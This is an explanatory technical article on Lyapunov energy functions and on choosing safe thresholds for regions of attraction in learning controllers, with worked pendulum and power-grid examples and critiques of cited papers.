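A quadratic energy function takes very little computation. For a system with ten states, it has 55 coefficients, which can be found by solving a set of linear equations. Jones and Peet note in *Converse Lyapunov Functions and Converging Inner Approximations to Maximal Regions of Attraction* that a linear system has a quadratic Lyapunov function exactly when it is stable, so the method works for every stable linear system. For a nonlinear system, it guarantees only some region around the goal, which may be small. That is often enough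 for a learning controller's initial safe region.

In *Lyapunov-Based Certified Region-of-Attraction Estimation for Constrained LQR-Controlled Systems*, Coskun and colleagues use an energy function for a pendulum that combines a quadratic term with a physical energy term. The motor's maximum torque is a half, a quarter or an eighth of the peak gravity torque, so it cannot hold the pendulum horizontal. The quadratic term comes from the accumulated quadratic cost that their controller, a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), minimises for the linearised system. The physical term approximates the energy that the pendulum must gain or lose to arrive upright at rest. If the pendulum is falling outwards, its kinetic energy is added to the potential energy it has to regain, and if it is swinging back, the two offset each other.

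Demirhan Coskun and colleagues explain that the physical term alone is not guaranteed to decrease under this controller. They also claim that it is positive everywhere except at the goal, but this is wrong because the term is zero whenever the pendulum is swinging back with exactly the energy it needs to reach the goal. For their 0.45-metre pendulum, this happens at 0.5 radians and 2.31 radians per second, for example. Adding the quadratic makes the sum positive and, with enough weight, makes it decrease near the goal. The researchers report larger regions than the quadratic alone gives, but they set the weight by hand and find the threshold by random sampling, which does not prove that it is valid.

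### The cost-to-go of a reinforcement learner

The value of the quadratic from the Lyapunov equation at a state is also the total of θ² + ω² accumulated along the linearised motion from that state to the goal, because the quadratic falls at the rate θ² + ω² and ends at zero. Reinforcement learning computes the same kind of total for nonlinear dynamics. Each step has a cost r(x, u), which is positive away from the goal, and the cost-to-go of a state is the sum of the costs from there onwards under the current controller. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the cost-to-go as v in their experiments, so training also produces an energy function.

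Let F(x) again be the next state. Without discounting, the cost-to-go satisfies

v(x) = r(x, π(x)) + v(F(x)).

Away from the goal, r is positive, so v(F(x)) = v(x) − r(x, π(x)) < v(x), which is the decrease condition. Berkenkamp and colleagues print the inequality backwards, as v(x) ≤ v(F(x)), which would mean the energy never falls. The correct inequality supports their conclusion that the value function is a Lyapunov function.

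Discounting is a more serious gap. Most reinforcement learners multiply a cost that lies t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1, and the experiments in the same paper do so too. The equation becomes v(x) = r(x, π(x)) + γv(F(x)), and therefore

v(F(x)) = (v(x) − r(x, π(x))) / γ.

This is below v(x) only if r(x, π(x)) > (1 − γ)v(x). With γ = 0.99, the cost of the current step must exceed 1% of the discounted cost-to-go.

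A system can easily fail this test. Suppose the closed loop multiplies the state by 1.02 at every step, the cost is x² and γ is 0.9. The discounted sum v is about 15.7x², which is finite, smooth and zero only at the goal. But the state moves further from the goal and v rises at every step. The system fails the test because (1 − γ)v is 1.57x², which exceeds the stage cost of x². If discounting is heavy and the cost penalizes actions heavily, the controller with the lowest discounted cost may let the state drift in this way.

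A trained cost-to-go is also only approximate. Berkenkamp and colleagues represent it by dividing the state space into triangles and interpolating linearly within each. If the discounted equation holds only up to an error ε, then r must exceed (1 − γ)v + ε to guarantee that v decreases. This is impossible very close to the goal, where r shrinks to zero. Their safety guarantee still holds because their algorithm treats the cost-to-go as a candidate and tests the decrease separately. The method suits a designer who is training a controller anyway, as long as the designer keeps that separate test.

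### Polynomials from sum-of-squares optimisation

The level sets of a higher-degree polynomial can follow a bent boundary more closely than an ellipse can, because the polynomial has more coefficients. The difficulty is ensuring that the polynomial is positive. Sum-of-squares optimisation restricts the search to polynomials that are sums of squares of other polynomials, which can never be negative. Jones and Peet present it as an extension of the quadratic case. The designer writes v = Z(x)ᵀPZ(x), where Z(x) lists all products of the state variables up to a chosen degree, and the computer searches for a suitable P. The method can also ensure that v decreases by requiring an expression built from −dv/dt to be a sum of squares.

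The dynamics have to be polynomial too. For a pendulum, the designer can replace sin θ with a polynomial approximation, or treat sin θ and cos θ as additional variables whose squares add up to 1.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of states. For products up to degree three, Z has 10 entries and P has 55 distinct coefficients with two states. With ten states, Z has 286 entries and P has 41,041 distinct coefficients.

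Finding the largest region is also a harder kind of problem than finding any region. Mohammadi and Peet (2017), in *Estimating the Region of Attraction Using Polynomial Optimization*, point out that finding a v that falls throughout a fixed bounded set is a convex problem, so a solver cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Finding the v with the largest sublevel set is not convex, because v must fall on a region that v itself defines, which makes unknown coefficients multiply one another. Mohammadi and Peet propose keeping the set fixed during each search and enlarging it between searches until no solution exists. They conjecture that this pushes v towards the best shape, but call the conjecture purely speculative.

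Some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. Jones and Peet cite polynomial systems that reach the goal from every starting state but have no polynomial Lyapunov function valid for all those states. One of these systems has none even in a small neighbourhood of the goal. If trajectories near the goal converge exponentially, however, a polynomial Lyapunov function always exists in some region around it.

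Mohammadi and Peet prove that polynomial sublevel sets can come within any chosen distance of the whole region of attraction, provided that the region is bounded and has a sufficiently smooth energy function that grows to infinity at its edge. The theorem gives no bound on the polynomial degree required, and a designer can't easily check the smoothness assumption.

### Zubov's equation

A function that grows to infinity at an unknown edge is awkward to compute. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov compressed it into the range from 0 to 1. One form of his equation, with F(x) now the velocity of the state, is

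∇v(x)·F(x) = −‖x‖²(1 − v(x)),  v(0) = 0,

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the goal. If the goal is exponentially stable, the solution on the region of attraction is

v(x) = 1 − exp(−∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖² dt),

where x(t) is the trajectory that starts at x. The integral is a cost-to-go again, with the squared distance as the cost. From any state in the region of attraction it is finite, so v is below 1. From any other state it is infinite, and v equals 1. The set where v(x) < 1 is therefore the whole region of attraction, and V(c) fills it as c approaches 1.

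Giesl and Hafstein, in *Computation of Lyapunov functions using Zubov's equation and meshless collocation*, test their method on a system that spirals into the origin from anywhere inside the unit circle:

dx/dt = −x(1 − x² − y²) + y,  dy/dt = −y(1 − x² − y²) − x.

The distance from the origin, ρ, satisfies dρ/dt = −ρ(1 − ρ²), so the integral has the closed form −0.5 ln(1 − ρ²), which gives v = 1 − √(1 − ρ²). The value of v is 0.2 at ρ = 0.6 and 0.86 at ρ = 0.99, and it reaches 1 at the circle ρ = 1. With the threshold c = 0.9, the region where v ≤ c covers 99 per cent of the disc's area.

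For this system, x² + y² would work equally well, because the region is a disc. Zubov's equation is more useful for the other example, the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, where the boundary of the region is a closed orbit that no ellipse matches.

Giesl and Hafstein solve a version of the equation with an extra factor, √(1 + ‖F(x)‖²), on the right. This factor has the same effect as slowing the system to a speed below 1 everywhere, so no trajectory can go to infinity in finite time. They build v from bump-shaped functions centred on a grid, with 846 points for the disc and 1,574 for the oscillator, and require the equation to hold at each point, which leaves only a set of linear equations to solve. In their plots, the energy falls throughout the region for thresholds up to 0.9 for the disc and 0.97 for the oscillator.

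The method's error bound assumes that the grid points lie inside the region of attraction, which the designer does not know in advance, and both examples include points outside it. The method suits systems with awkwardly shaped regions of attraction but few states, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of states.

Jones and Peet choose polynomial energy functions by approximating a function of Zubov's type. They replace the exponent in Zubov's function with −λ∫‖x(t)‖^(2β) dt and show that for large enough λ and β the resulting function W is Lipschitz continuous on the whole space, so polynomials can approximate it. They then search for a polynomial J that lies above W everywhere on the chosen domain. Wherever J is below 1, W is also below 1, so the region J(x) < 1 lies inside the region of attraction.

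The conditions that keep J above W are linear in J, so the search stays convex. As the degree rises, the volume of the true region that the estimate misses shrinks to zero. Jones and Peet still assume a bounded region and an exponentially stable goal, but unlike Mohammadi and Peet, they do not assume a smooth energy function. Volume is the weaker measure of fit, though, because the estimate can miss a long thin spike that has almost no volume.

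### Neural networks that are positive by construction

A neural network can give the level sets almost any shape, but an ordinary network is not guaranteed to be positive away from the goal. The designer must either prove positivity in addition to the decrease condition, or use an architecture that guarantees it. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) compares both approaches with a quadratic energy function.

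Their most successful architecture is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, or PLNet. It computes

v(x) = 0.5‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where G is a network that maps the state space to itself and changes every distance by a factor between μ and ν, with μ positive. The energy is thus half the squared distance to the goal after G has warped the space. Since G cannot bring two different states together, v is zero only at the goal, and

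0.5μ²‖x‖² ≤ v(x) ≤ 0.5ν²‖x‖².

The main experiment uses μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, so the farthest state on any level set is at most four times as far from the goal as the nearest. Every region is a single warped disc, without the separate pieces that a less restricted v can produce.

Two other designs use input-convex networks, which are positive by construction and have only convex regions. To keep the function positive, one adds the squared distance and the other adds the sum of the absolute values of the states. An ordinary network with such an absolute-value term is also positive by construction. The remaining candidates are an ordinary network without an added term, whose positivity a solver has to check, and a quadratic with a fixed P. The neural energy functions each have between 321 and 342 trainable parameters.

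Ledesma Martin and Pauli ran each design with five random seeds on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and steering a vehicle along a circle. They first trained a neural controller to imitate an LQR, then fitted v to that controller, and then trained the two together while searching for states where v rose. With the quadratic, they trained only the controller. They gave a solver 15 minutes to prove that the energy function decreases throughout a square around the goal, except in a small neighbourhood of the goal. They then enlarged the square without retraining, as far as the proof still succeeded. The table gives the mean certified areas, counting failed runs as zero.

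| Energy function | Pendulum, initial | Pendulum, expanded | Path tracking, initial | Path tracking, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Input-convex, absolute-value term | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Input-convex, squared term | 34 | 212 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Ordinary network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Ordinary network, absolute-value term | 25 | 112 | 7.4 | 8.6 |

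After expansion, the PLNet's mean area is about two and a half times the quadratic's on the pendulum, but on path tracking the quadratic's is more than twice the PLNet's. The quadratic also beats the other four networks in every column, so flexibility alone does not produce a larger region.

A further experiment supports the same conclusion. With μ fixed at 0.5, raising ν from 1 to 16 gives the network more freedom to warp the space, but it reduced the certified pendulum area from 1,511 to 232. The tightest bounds also did best on path tracking, with an area of 27, though this is still less than half the quadratic's mean. These figures come from a single seed, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli caution that overly tight bounds can make training fail. Still, the best networks in this experiment had the roundest level sets. A quadratic can also have perfectly round level sets, so tuning P instead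 of fixing it might close some of the gap on the pendulum.

The pendulum task is also easier than it sounds. The pendulum weighs 0.15 kilograms and is 0.5 metres long, so gravity exerts a torque of at most 0.15 × 9.81 × 0.5, or about 0.74 newton-metres, while the motor can supply 6. The motor can therefore lift the pendulum from any angle. Balancing with a weak motor is dangerous because the pendulum can tip too far for the motor to lift it back, but that can't happen here.

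The square extends to 12 radians at first and up to 30 after expansion, which is nearly five full turns. Part of the 821 therefore comes from states more than a full turn from the goal, even though a full turn returns the pendulum to the same physical position. The comparison helps show how the six designs perform against a solver, but it is weak evidence about which one would give the largest region for a motor that is barely strong enough.

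### The safety index: an energy function without a goal

A robot that works among people may have obstacles to avoid but no state to return to. For this case, Changliu Liu and her colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University build an energy function from the safety constraint. They call it a safety index, φ, and low values are safe. Unlike v, φ can be negative and need not be zero at any goal, so −φ serves as a barrier function.

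In *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2024) reject the obvious index for avoiding a collision, φ₀ = d_min − d, because it ignores speed. Here d is the distance to the obstacle and d_min is the smallest distance allowed. A car farther than d_min from an obstacle would count as safe even if it could no longer brake in time.

There is a mathematical side to the same problem. A motor or a brake sets the acceleration, while the rate at which the distance changes depends on the present velocity. At the moment the vehicle reaches the limit, no action can change dφ₀/dt. The safety index therefore adds time derivatives of the constraint:

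φ = φ₀ + k₁ dφ₀/dt + … + kₙ dⁿφ₀/dtⁿ.

The designer includes just enough derivatives for the action to appear in dφ/dt. The weights must make every root of 1 + k₁s + … + kₙsⁿ real and negative, which prevents the distance from overshooting its limit. With one derivative, the index is φ = d_min − d − k(dd/dt). When the robot approaches the obstacle, dd/dt is negative and the last term raises the index. If φ stays at or below zero, the gap d − d_min shrinks at a rate of at most (d − d_min)/k, so it can approach zero but never reach it.

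A robot that is too close but backing away fast also has a negative φ, so the safe set consists of the states where both φ and φ₀ are at most zero.

Limited braking restricts the choice of k in the index φ = 1 + ks − d, where s is a robot's speed towards a wall and d is its distance from the wall. Suppose the robot drives at up to 4 metres per second, brakes at up to 1 metre per second squared and must stay at least 1 metre from the wall. Under full braking, dφ/dt is s − k, so the controller can keep φ from rising at every speed only if k is at least 4. Zhao and colleagues' general design rule gives the same bound. With k = 4, keeping φ at or below zero at top speed requires a distance of 17 metres, although the robot could brake in time from 9. The index 1 + s²/2 − d, which uses the actual stopping distance, would require exactly 9 metres but leave no margin if the brakes were weaker than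 assumed.

The form of the index greatly affects how cautious it is. *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions* (Wei and Liu, 2019) uses squared distances, φ = d_min² − d² − k(dd/dt). For the robot just described, this index needs a k of about 256 and a distance of 32 metres at top speed. Wei and Liu assume unlimited actions, so they can choose a much smaller k.

Zhao and colleagues prove that their rule always leaves the robot a safe action and that the safe set is invariant. The simplest version of the proof assumes that only one obstacle is critical at a time and that the controller reacts almost continuously. In simulated navigation tasks, their method had no safety violations and earned about 95 per cent of the reward of leading safe-learning methods.

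A good index still needs a good control law. Wei and Liu compared five methods of keeping φ low, using the same form of φ for each, on four simulated robots: a ball, a unicycle, a two-joint arm and a four-joint arm. Each robot had to reach a series of goals near a moving human in 40 scenarios of 30 seconds each. They scored each method by the average number of goals reached at its most efficient setting that avoided every collision.

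On the two-joint arm, Wei and Liu's method scored 0.96, and a method that pushes the robot down the gradient of φ scored 0.03. The safe set algorithm, which forces φ down at a fixed rate whenever φ is zero or above, received no score because it collided. Wei and Liu's method also did best on the ball, but an older method beat it on the unicycle, by 3.23 to 3.13, and on the four-joint arm, by 5.83 to 5.23. In theory the safe set algorithm keeps its safe set invariant, but the theory assumes exact dynamics and continuous control. The simulation ran at 20 frames per second with noise, which probably explains the collisions.

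## Setting the threshold

Raising the threshold c adds states to V(c), and eventually adds one that breaks a condition for safety. At that state, the energy may fail to decrease, the angle or speed may exceed its limit, the control input needed may exceed what the motor can supply, or the state may lie outside the domain where the proof of decrease holds. Each condition sets an upper limit on c, and the designer uses the smallest.

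*Underapproximating Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (Serry and Liu, 2024) writes this rule as c = min{c₁, c₂}. Its bound guarantees that the energy falls for levels up to c₁, and the region fits inside a box of permitted states for levels up to c₂. *Explicit Reference Governor for Continuous Time Nonlinear Systems Subject to Convex Constraints* (Garone and Nicotra, 2014) computes a separate threshold for each constraint and also uses the smallest.

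### Fitting an ellipse inside a limit

Many limits have the form |aᵀx| ≤ b, where a is a list of weights. For a limit on the pendulum's angle alone, a = (1, 0). If v = xᵀPx, the largest threshold that respects the limit is

c = b² / (aᵀP⁻¹a).

Garone and Nicotra derive the formula by changing coordinates so that the ellipsoid becomes a ball. Let z = P^{1/2}x, where P^{1/2} is the positive symmetric matrix whose square is P. Then v = zᵀz, the squared distance from the origin, and V(c) is a ball of radius √c. The limit aᵀx = b becomes the plane qᵀz = b, with q = P^{−1/2}a, and the distance from the origin to this plane is b/‖q‖. The ball stays within the limit as long as √c is at most b/‖q‖. Squaring both sides gives the formula, because ‖q‖² = aᵀP⁻¹a. The last line of their proof has a stray factor of one half, but the formula is correct.

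At the largest c, the ellipse touches the limit at x = bP⁻¹a / (aᵀP⁻¹a). This is the state to examine when the threshold is smaller than hoped.

The formula also works for some energy functions that are not quadratic. If v(x) is at least xᵀPx everywhere, V(c) lies inside the corresponding ellipse, so the same c is valid, though it may be smaller than necessary. For example, the mechanical energy of the balancing pendulum, 0.5ω² + 1.5θ² − (1 − cos θ), is never less than 0.5ω² + θ². For an angle limit of 0.5 radians, the formula gives c = 0.25, while the exact value is 0.2526. The gap can be much larger when the energy function is a neural network with a loose lower bound.

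### The balancing pendulum's threshold

The balancing pendulum from the last section has v = 1.25θ² + 0.5θω + 0.375ω² and the controller u = −3θ − 2ω. The inverse of its matrix is

P⁻¹ = [[0.923, −0.615], [−0.615, 3.077]].

Suppose the angle must stay within 0.5 radians and the speed within 1 radian per second, and the motor can supply a torque of at most 1.5. The angle limit gives c = 0.5²/0.923 = 0.271, and the speed limit gives 1²/3.077 = 0.325. Because the torque is a weighted sum of the two states, the same formula handles it, with a = (3, 2):

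aᵀP⁻¹a = 9 × 0.923 − 12 × 0.615 + 4 × 3.077 ≈ 13.23,

so c = 1.5²/13.23 = 0.170.

The decrease condition needs a bound on the nonlinear part of

dv/dt = −θ² − ω² − (0.5θ + 0.75ω)(θ − sin θ).

The size of 0.5θ + 0.75ω is at most 0.901‖x‖, and that of θ − sin θ is at most |θ|³/6. Since |θ| is at most ‖x‖, the last term is at most 0.150θ²‖x‖². The first two terms add up to −‖x‖², so the energy falls wherever 0.150θ² is below 1, that is, wherever |θ| is below 2.58. Fitting the ellipse into this strip gives c of about 7.2.

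| Condition | Upper limit on c |
|---|---|
| Torque at most 1.5 | 0.170 |
| Angle at most 0.5 | 0.271 |
| Speed at most 1 | 0.325 |
| Bound on the decrease | about 7.2 |

The threshold is therefore 0.170. The region V(0.170) reaches angles up to 0.396 and speeds up to 0.723, and covers about 63 per cent of the area that the three limits permit. The figure of 7.2 comes from a cautious bound, but a sharper bound would not change the threshold, because the torque limit is far lower.

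If the pendulum starts at rest at 0.3 radians, its energy is 1.25 × 0.3² = 0.1125, so the region contains it. At rest at 0.4 radians, its energy is 0.2, which puts it outside. This second start is harmless in the linearised motion, because the required torque never exceeds 1.2 on the way back to upright. The region excludes it because other states with the same energy require more torque than the limit allows, up to 1.63. The torque limit touches the ellipse at an angle of 0.174 and an outward speed of 0.488, where the motor has to push the pendulum back and brake it at the same time.

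The designer can recover some of these states by including the motor's limit in the controller. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) clamps the controller's output to the permitted range, so the closed loop it tests includes a saturated motor. The torque limit then no longer requires a separate threshold, but it may make the decrease condition harder to satisfy.

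For the balancing pendulum, clamping raises c to 0.271. When the torque D given by the formula is above 1.5, the missing torque adds at most 0.64(D − 1.5) to dv/dt. The original decrease, θ² + ω², is at least D²/13, which exceeds that addition for every D up to 1.89, the largest D in V(0.271). The sine term is too small to matter where it opposes the decrease. The energy therefore still falls throughout V(0.271). This region is 59 per cent larger in area than V(0.170) and contains the start at 0.4.

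Actuator limits can restrict the safe region more than state limits do. In Serry and Liu's example of balancing a pole on a cart, the pole may lean by up to 45 degrees and the control input is limited to 1. Their controller multiplies the pole's angle by 11.39, so if the other states are zero, the pole can lean by only 0.088 radians, or 5 degrees, before the control input exceeds its limit.

In Serry and Liu's other example, a power system with two machines, the decrease condition sets the threshold. They report c = 2.9345, while the formula for their box of permitted states would allow 7.07. Their bound assumes that the nonlinear part of the dynamics always has its largest size and acts in the worst direction, which is safe but can make the threshold smaller than necessary. In spot checks around the edge of V(7.07), the energy also decreases, so a sharper proof might more than double the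 region's area.

### Physical energy and the lowest saddle

When v is physical energy, the decrease condition often holds for any threshold c, because friction removes energy everywhere. The shape of v then limits c. As c rises, the region around the goal spreads like water filling a basin, and it stays closed until the water reaches the lowest pass in the surrounding hills. At this pass, called a saddle, the energy has a maximum in one direction and a minimum in another.

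A saddle of a mechanical system's energy is an unstable resting state. For the hanging pendulum, the saddle is the upright position, where the energy is 19.62 joules. The threshold c must stay below this value, because a threshold of exactly 19.62 joules would include the upright state, from which the pendulum never returns to hanging.

Engineers use the same calculation to test whether a generator will stay in step with a power grid after a fault. For one generator connected to a much larger grid, the rotor angle δ obeys

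M d²δ/dt² = P_m − P_max sin δ − D dδ/dt,

where M measures the rotor's inertia, P_m is the mechanical power from the turbine, P_max is the most electrical power the connection can carry, and D is the damping. The equation is that of a pendulum under a constant push.

At half its maximum power, the generator has sin δ = 0.5 at rest. It is stable at 30 degrees and unstable at 150. Relative to the stable angle δ_s, the energy is

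v = 0.5M(dδ/dt)² − P_m(δ − δ_s) − P_max(cos δ − cos δ_s).

The difference between 30 and 150 degrees is 2.094 radians, so the energy at the unstable state at 150 degrees is (1.732 − 0.5 × 2.094)P_max, or about 0.685 P_max. This is the critical energy, because the nearest unstable state in the other direction, at −210 degrees, has a higher energy of 3.83 P_max.

During a short circuit, the generator delivers little power while the turbine keeps driving it, so the rotor speeds up. When the circuit breakers clear the fault, engineers can evaluate v. If the rotor is still on the stable side of 150 degrees and v is below the critical energy of 0.685 P_max, the rotor will settle back to 30 degrees. Otherwise it may swing past 150 degrees and fall out of step. The critical energy shrinks quickly as the load rises. In Serry and Liu's two-machine example, where the load is 87 per cent of maximum power,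 the critical energy is only 0.093 P_max.

A grid with many generators has many unstable equilibria, and power engineers choose between two of them to set the threshold. The closest unstable equilibrium is the one with the lowest energy on the boundary of the region of attraction. The controlling unstable equilibrium for a particular fault is the one whose incoming trajectories the grid's state would cross if that fault lasted too long.

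For example, two generators with the same P_max might feed a large grid without affecting each other, one at 50 per cent of maximum power and the other at 70. Their critical energies are 0.685 and 0.315, in units of P_max, and the total energy is the sum of their energies. The closest unstable equilibrium therefore gives a threshold of c = 0.315. If a fault gives the first generator an energy of 0.5 and leaves the other undisturbed, the first generator will recover because its energy is below 0.685. But the total energy is above 0.315, so this threshold does not guarantee recovery. The controlling equilibrium for this fault has an energy of 0.685, and using that as the threshold correctly classifies the fault as harmless.

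However, V(0.685) is not a safe region. A different fault could give the second generator an energy of 0.5 and pull it out of step while the total stayed below 0.685. The higher threshold is valid only for the fault that produced it. A learning controller may reach a state by any route, so the threshold for its region must be the energy at the closest unstable equilibrium.

### Searching for the largest threshold

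When no formula is available, the designer can test different thresholds, using bisection to search efficiently. Yang and colleagues start from an estimate. If a verifier proves that it works, they multiply it by a fixed factor until a proof fails. If the first proof fails, they divide the estimate by that factor until a proof succeeds. This gives them one threshold that the verifier can prove works and a higher one that it cannot. They then test the midpoint and keep the half of the interval with a successful proof at the bottom and a failed one at the top.

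Ten such tests shrink the interval about a thousandfold. The method works because if every state in V(c) passes, so does every state in a smaller sublevel set. A test may fail only because the verifier's bounds were too loose, in which case the final c is smaller than necessary but still safe.

Verification time depends on the verifier. Yang and colleagues report times from 33 seconds for a pendulum to 8.9 hours for a simulated quadrotor that navigates by lidar.

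Finding the true maximum is harder. Mohammadi and Peet's search for the best v is non-convex, and so is choosing c, even after v is fixed. Permenter, Wampler and Tedrake, in *A Numerical Algebraic Geometry Approach To Regional Stability Analysis of Polynomial Systems*, state the continuous-time problem exactly. If the energy falls near the goal, the largest threshold the decrease condition allows is the smallest value of v among the states, other than the goal, where dv/dt = 0. These states usually form a curved surface, and v can have several local minima on it.

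Their example is the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, with

dx/dt = −y,  dy/dt = x²y + x − y,  v = 1.5x² − xy + y².

Differentiating v gives dv/dt = −x² − y² − x³y + 2x²y². On the curve where this is zero, v has a local minimum of 2.420 near (1.08, 1.52) and a lower one of 2.304 near (0.86, −0.75). Each has a mirror image on the other side of the origin.

A solver that only moves downhill could stop at 2.420, a local minimum. In many optimisation problems that would give only a slightly worse answer, but here the answer is unsafe because energy rises on part of the boundary of V(2.420), so trajectories cross it outwards.

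Permenter and colleagues avoid this by finding every candidate for the minimum. At a minimum where the surface dv/dt = 0 is smooth, the level set of v is tangent to that surface, which gives a system of polynomial equations. To solve it, they start from a simpler system whose solutions they know, gradually deform it into the original system and track every solution as it changes. They search separately for points where the surface is not smooth.

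Computing the threshold for the Van der Pol oscillator took 0.6 seconds. A two-link robot arm required following 1,228 solution paths, which took 8.6 seconds. A three-link arm required 11,945 paths and 280 seconds, and a four-link arm required 106,633 paths and nearly three hours. Permenter and colleagues replaced the arm's dynamics with a third-order polynomial, so their thresholds are exact for the polynomial but only approximate for the arm.

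Designers often resort to heuristic search for larger systems. *Estimating regions of asymptotic stability of nonlinear systems*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, uses a genetic algorithm to find the bounding level set for models of power electronics with between 6 and 75 states. The genetic algorithm was the most effective of the three optimisation methods the thesis compares, and the resulting regions were checked by simulation. If the search finds a state in the region where the energy does not fall, c must be lower, but the search can miss such states, so finding none does not prove that c is low enough.

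### Staying inside the verified box

Most verifiers check that the energy decreases within a box, so the threshold c must also be low enough to keep the state inside that box. In continuous time, c only needs to be below the lowest energy on the box's boundary, since a trajectory must cross the boundary to leave.

In discrete time, a state can jump over the edge of the region. With the earlier energy function on a line, for example, the state could jump past x = 1, where the energy is 2, to x = 3, where the energy is only 0.5.

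Ledesma Martin and Pauli prevent this with a rule about the states just outside the box. Let X be the verified box and X_outer a larger box that contains every state the system can reach from X in one step. The states in X_outer but not in X form a ring around the box. The designer sets c below the lowest energy in the ring. A state in the region then can't jump out of X, because its energy starts at c or less and falls with each step, while every state in the ring has an energy above c. On the line, if the verified interval ends at x = 1 and one step can reach x = 3, the rule lowers the limit on c from 2 to 0.5 or less.

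The region should then be V(c) ∩ X, the part of V(c) inside the box. Ledesma Martin and Pauli include this intersection in their algorithm, but in their proposition they define the region over the whole space and claim that it lies inside X. An energy function could fall below c again beyond X_outer, and the ring rule would not detect this.

The omission is harmless for three of the designs, the PLNet and the two input-convex networks. Their sublevel sets are connected, so one that contains the goal cannot extend past the ring without crossing it. The sublevel sets of an ordinary network are not guaranteed to be connected.

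The ring rule can also be too cautious. A safe region needs every state in V(c) ∩ X to have its next state in X, and *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) defines the region by this property. Yang and colleagues test it directly. For each state in the box, their verifier must show either that v(x) is at least c, or that the energy falls by a required fraction and the next state is in the box.

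Yang and colleagues illustrate the gain with a two-dimensional system that multiplies the state by 0.9 at every step. Let v = x² + y², and let the box extend from −1 to 1 in each direction. The lowest energy outside the box is 1, so the ring rule gives at most the disc of radius 1, which has area 3.14. But no state in the box ever leaves it, and the direct test can certify the whole box, which has area 4. On networks trained with Wu and colleagues' code, the direct test also found larger regions for a pendulum and a vehicle following a path.

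The gain depends on the closed loop not pushing states out through the sides of the box. The balancing pendulum's closed loop does push states out at the angle limit. If the pendulum is at 0.5 radians and still moving outwards, it will exceed the limit a moment later, whatever the motor does. The energy region therefore has to curve inwards before it reaches that side.

### Enlarging the box ring by ring

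If the box limits c, the designer can try to verify a larger box. Ledesma Martin and Pauli keep the controller and the energy function fixed and test the decrease on a thin square ring around the box, without retesting the interior. If the proof succeeds, they add the ring to the box and try the next ring. They stop at the first failure or at a preset size, then recompute c from the states just outside the final box.

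For a quadratic v, doubling the width of the box multiplies this limit on c by four and, with two states, also multiplies the region's area by four. In the pendulum experiment, the quadratic's region had an area of 60.45 when the square extended to 12 in each direction. Extending the square to 30 should multiply the area by 6.25, to 377.8, which is the largest area that Ledesma Martin and Pauli report for the quadratic. Their mean and spread imply that four of the five runs reached the preset maximum of 30 and the other stopped at 16, so the preset maximum determined the quadratic's threshold in most runs.

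A larger box does not help much if the region fits it badly. On the pendulum, the PLNet's region was much larger than the quadratic's, although their squares extended almost equally far, to 28.2 and 27.2 on average. The quadratic's ellipse is long and narrow, so it reaches the sides of the square while leaving much of the square uncovered.

The procedure also requires the energy to fall throughout each ring, including corners outside the final region. This requirement was too strict for Yang and colleagues' quadrotor. When they required the energy to fall on the whole box, a search always found states where it did not. They obtained a certified region by requiring the decrease only on the sublevel set.

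Serry and Liu enlarge the region without raising c. They start with V(c), add every permitted state that enters it in one step, and repeat this with the enlarged region. To check whether a state belongs to the region after 80 rounds, the designer simulates 80 steps from that state and confirms that the system stays within its limits and ends in V(c).

In the two-machine example, the original ellipse reaches a rotor angle of only 0.40. After 80 rounds, the region includes the starting state with an angle of 1 and a speed of −0.2. It correctly excludes the starting state at rest at an angle of −1, from which the system exceeds the limits before it settles. Checking each state takes one short simulation, but the region no longer has a simple formula, so it is harder to prove that it contains a whole set of states.

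### A large threshold or a small one

A larger c gives a learning controller more room to explore and lets the machine start from more states, but it reduces the safety margin. At the largest permitted threshold, the worst state in V(c) is exactly on a limit, so any error in the model or the measurement can push the machine past it.

For the balancing pendulum without clamping, the largest torque demand in V(c) is √(13.23c). Lowering c from 0.170 to 0.100 reduces it from 1.5 to 1.15, which leaves 0.35 of the motor's torque in reserve but shrinks the region's area by 41 per cent. The volume of a region with n states is proportional to c^{n/2}, so the same reduction in c would remove about 93 per cent of the volume of a ten-state region.

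Persistent disturbances keep the energy from settling below a certain level, so c must stay above that level. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes this in its safety proof. If the dynamics are uncertain, a small c is a sensible start, and a learning controller can raise c as it collects data.

A threshold that is too large can go unnoticed for a long time, because the system still recovers from most starting states. Suppose the balancing pendulum's motor can supply a torque of only 0.3 instead of 1.5. The torque limit then gives c = 0.0068, but the designer overlooks this and keeps c = 0.271 from the angle limit. The pendulum recovers from rest at 0.1 radians, where gravity pulls with only 0.1. At rest at 0.4 radians, its energy is 0.2, well below the threshold, but gravity pulls with sin 0.4 = 0.389, more than the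 motor can resist.

The pendulum tips outwards at once and its energy rises. After about one second it passes 0.44 radians and leaves V(0.271), and after about three and a half seconds it is horizontal. The rise in energy is an earlier warning sign than the angle, because it starts while the pendulum is still within every stated limit. Under a valid certificate, only disturbances or measurement error could explain such a rise.

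A correct threshold can also become too large when the goal moves. In Garone and Nicotra's formula, c is proportional to the square of b, the distance between the goal and the limit. For example, a system with the pendulum's P and an angle limit of 0.5 might be resting at its goal of 0. If an operator suddenly moves the goal to 0.3, the threshold drops from 0.271 to 0.043, and the energy of the resting state rises from 0 to 0.1125 because v now measures the distance from the new goal. The state is then outside the region, even though it has not moved.

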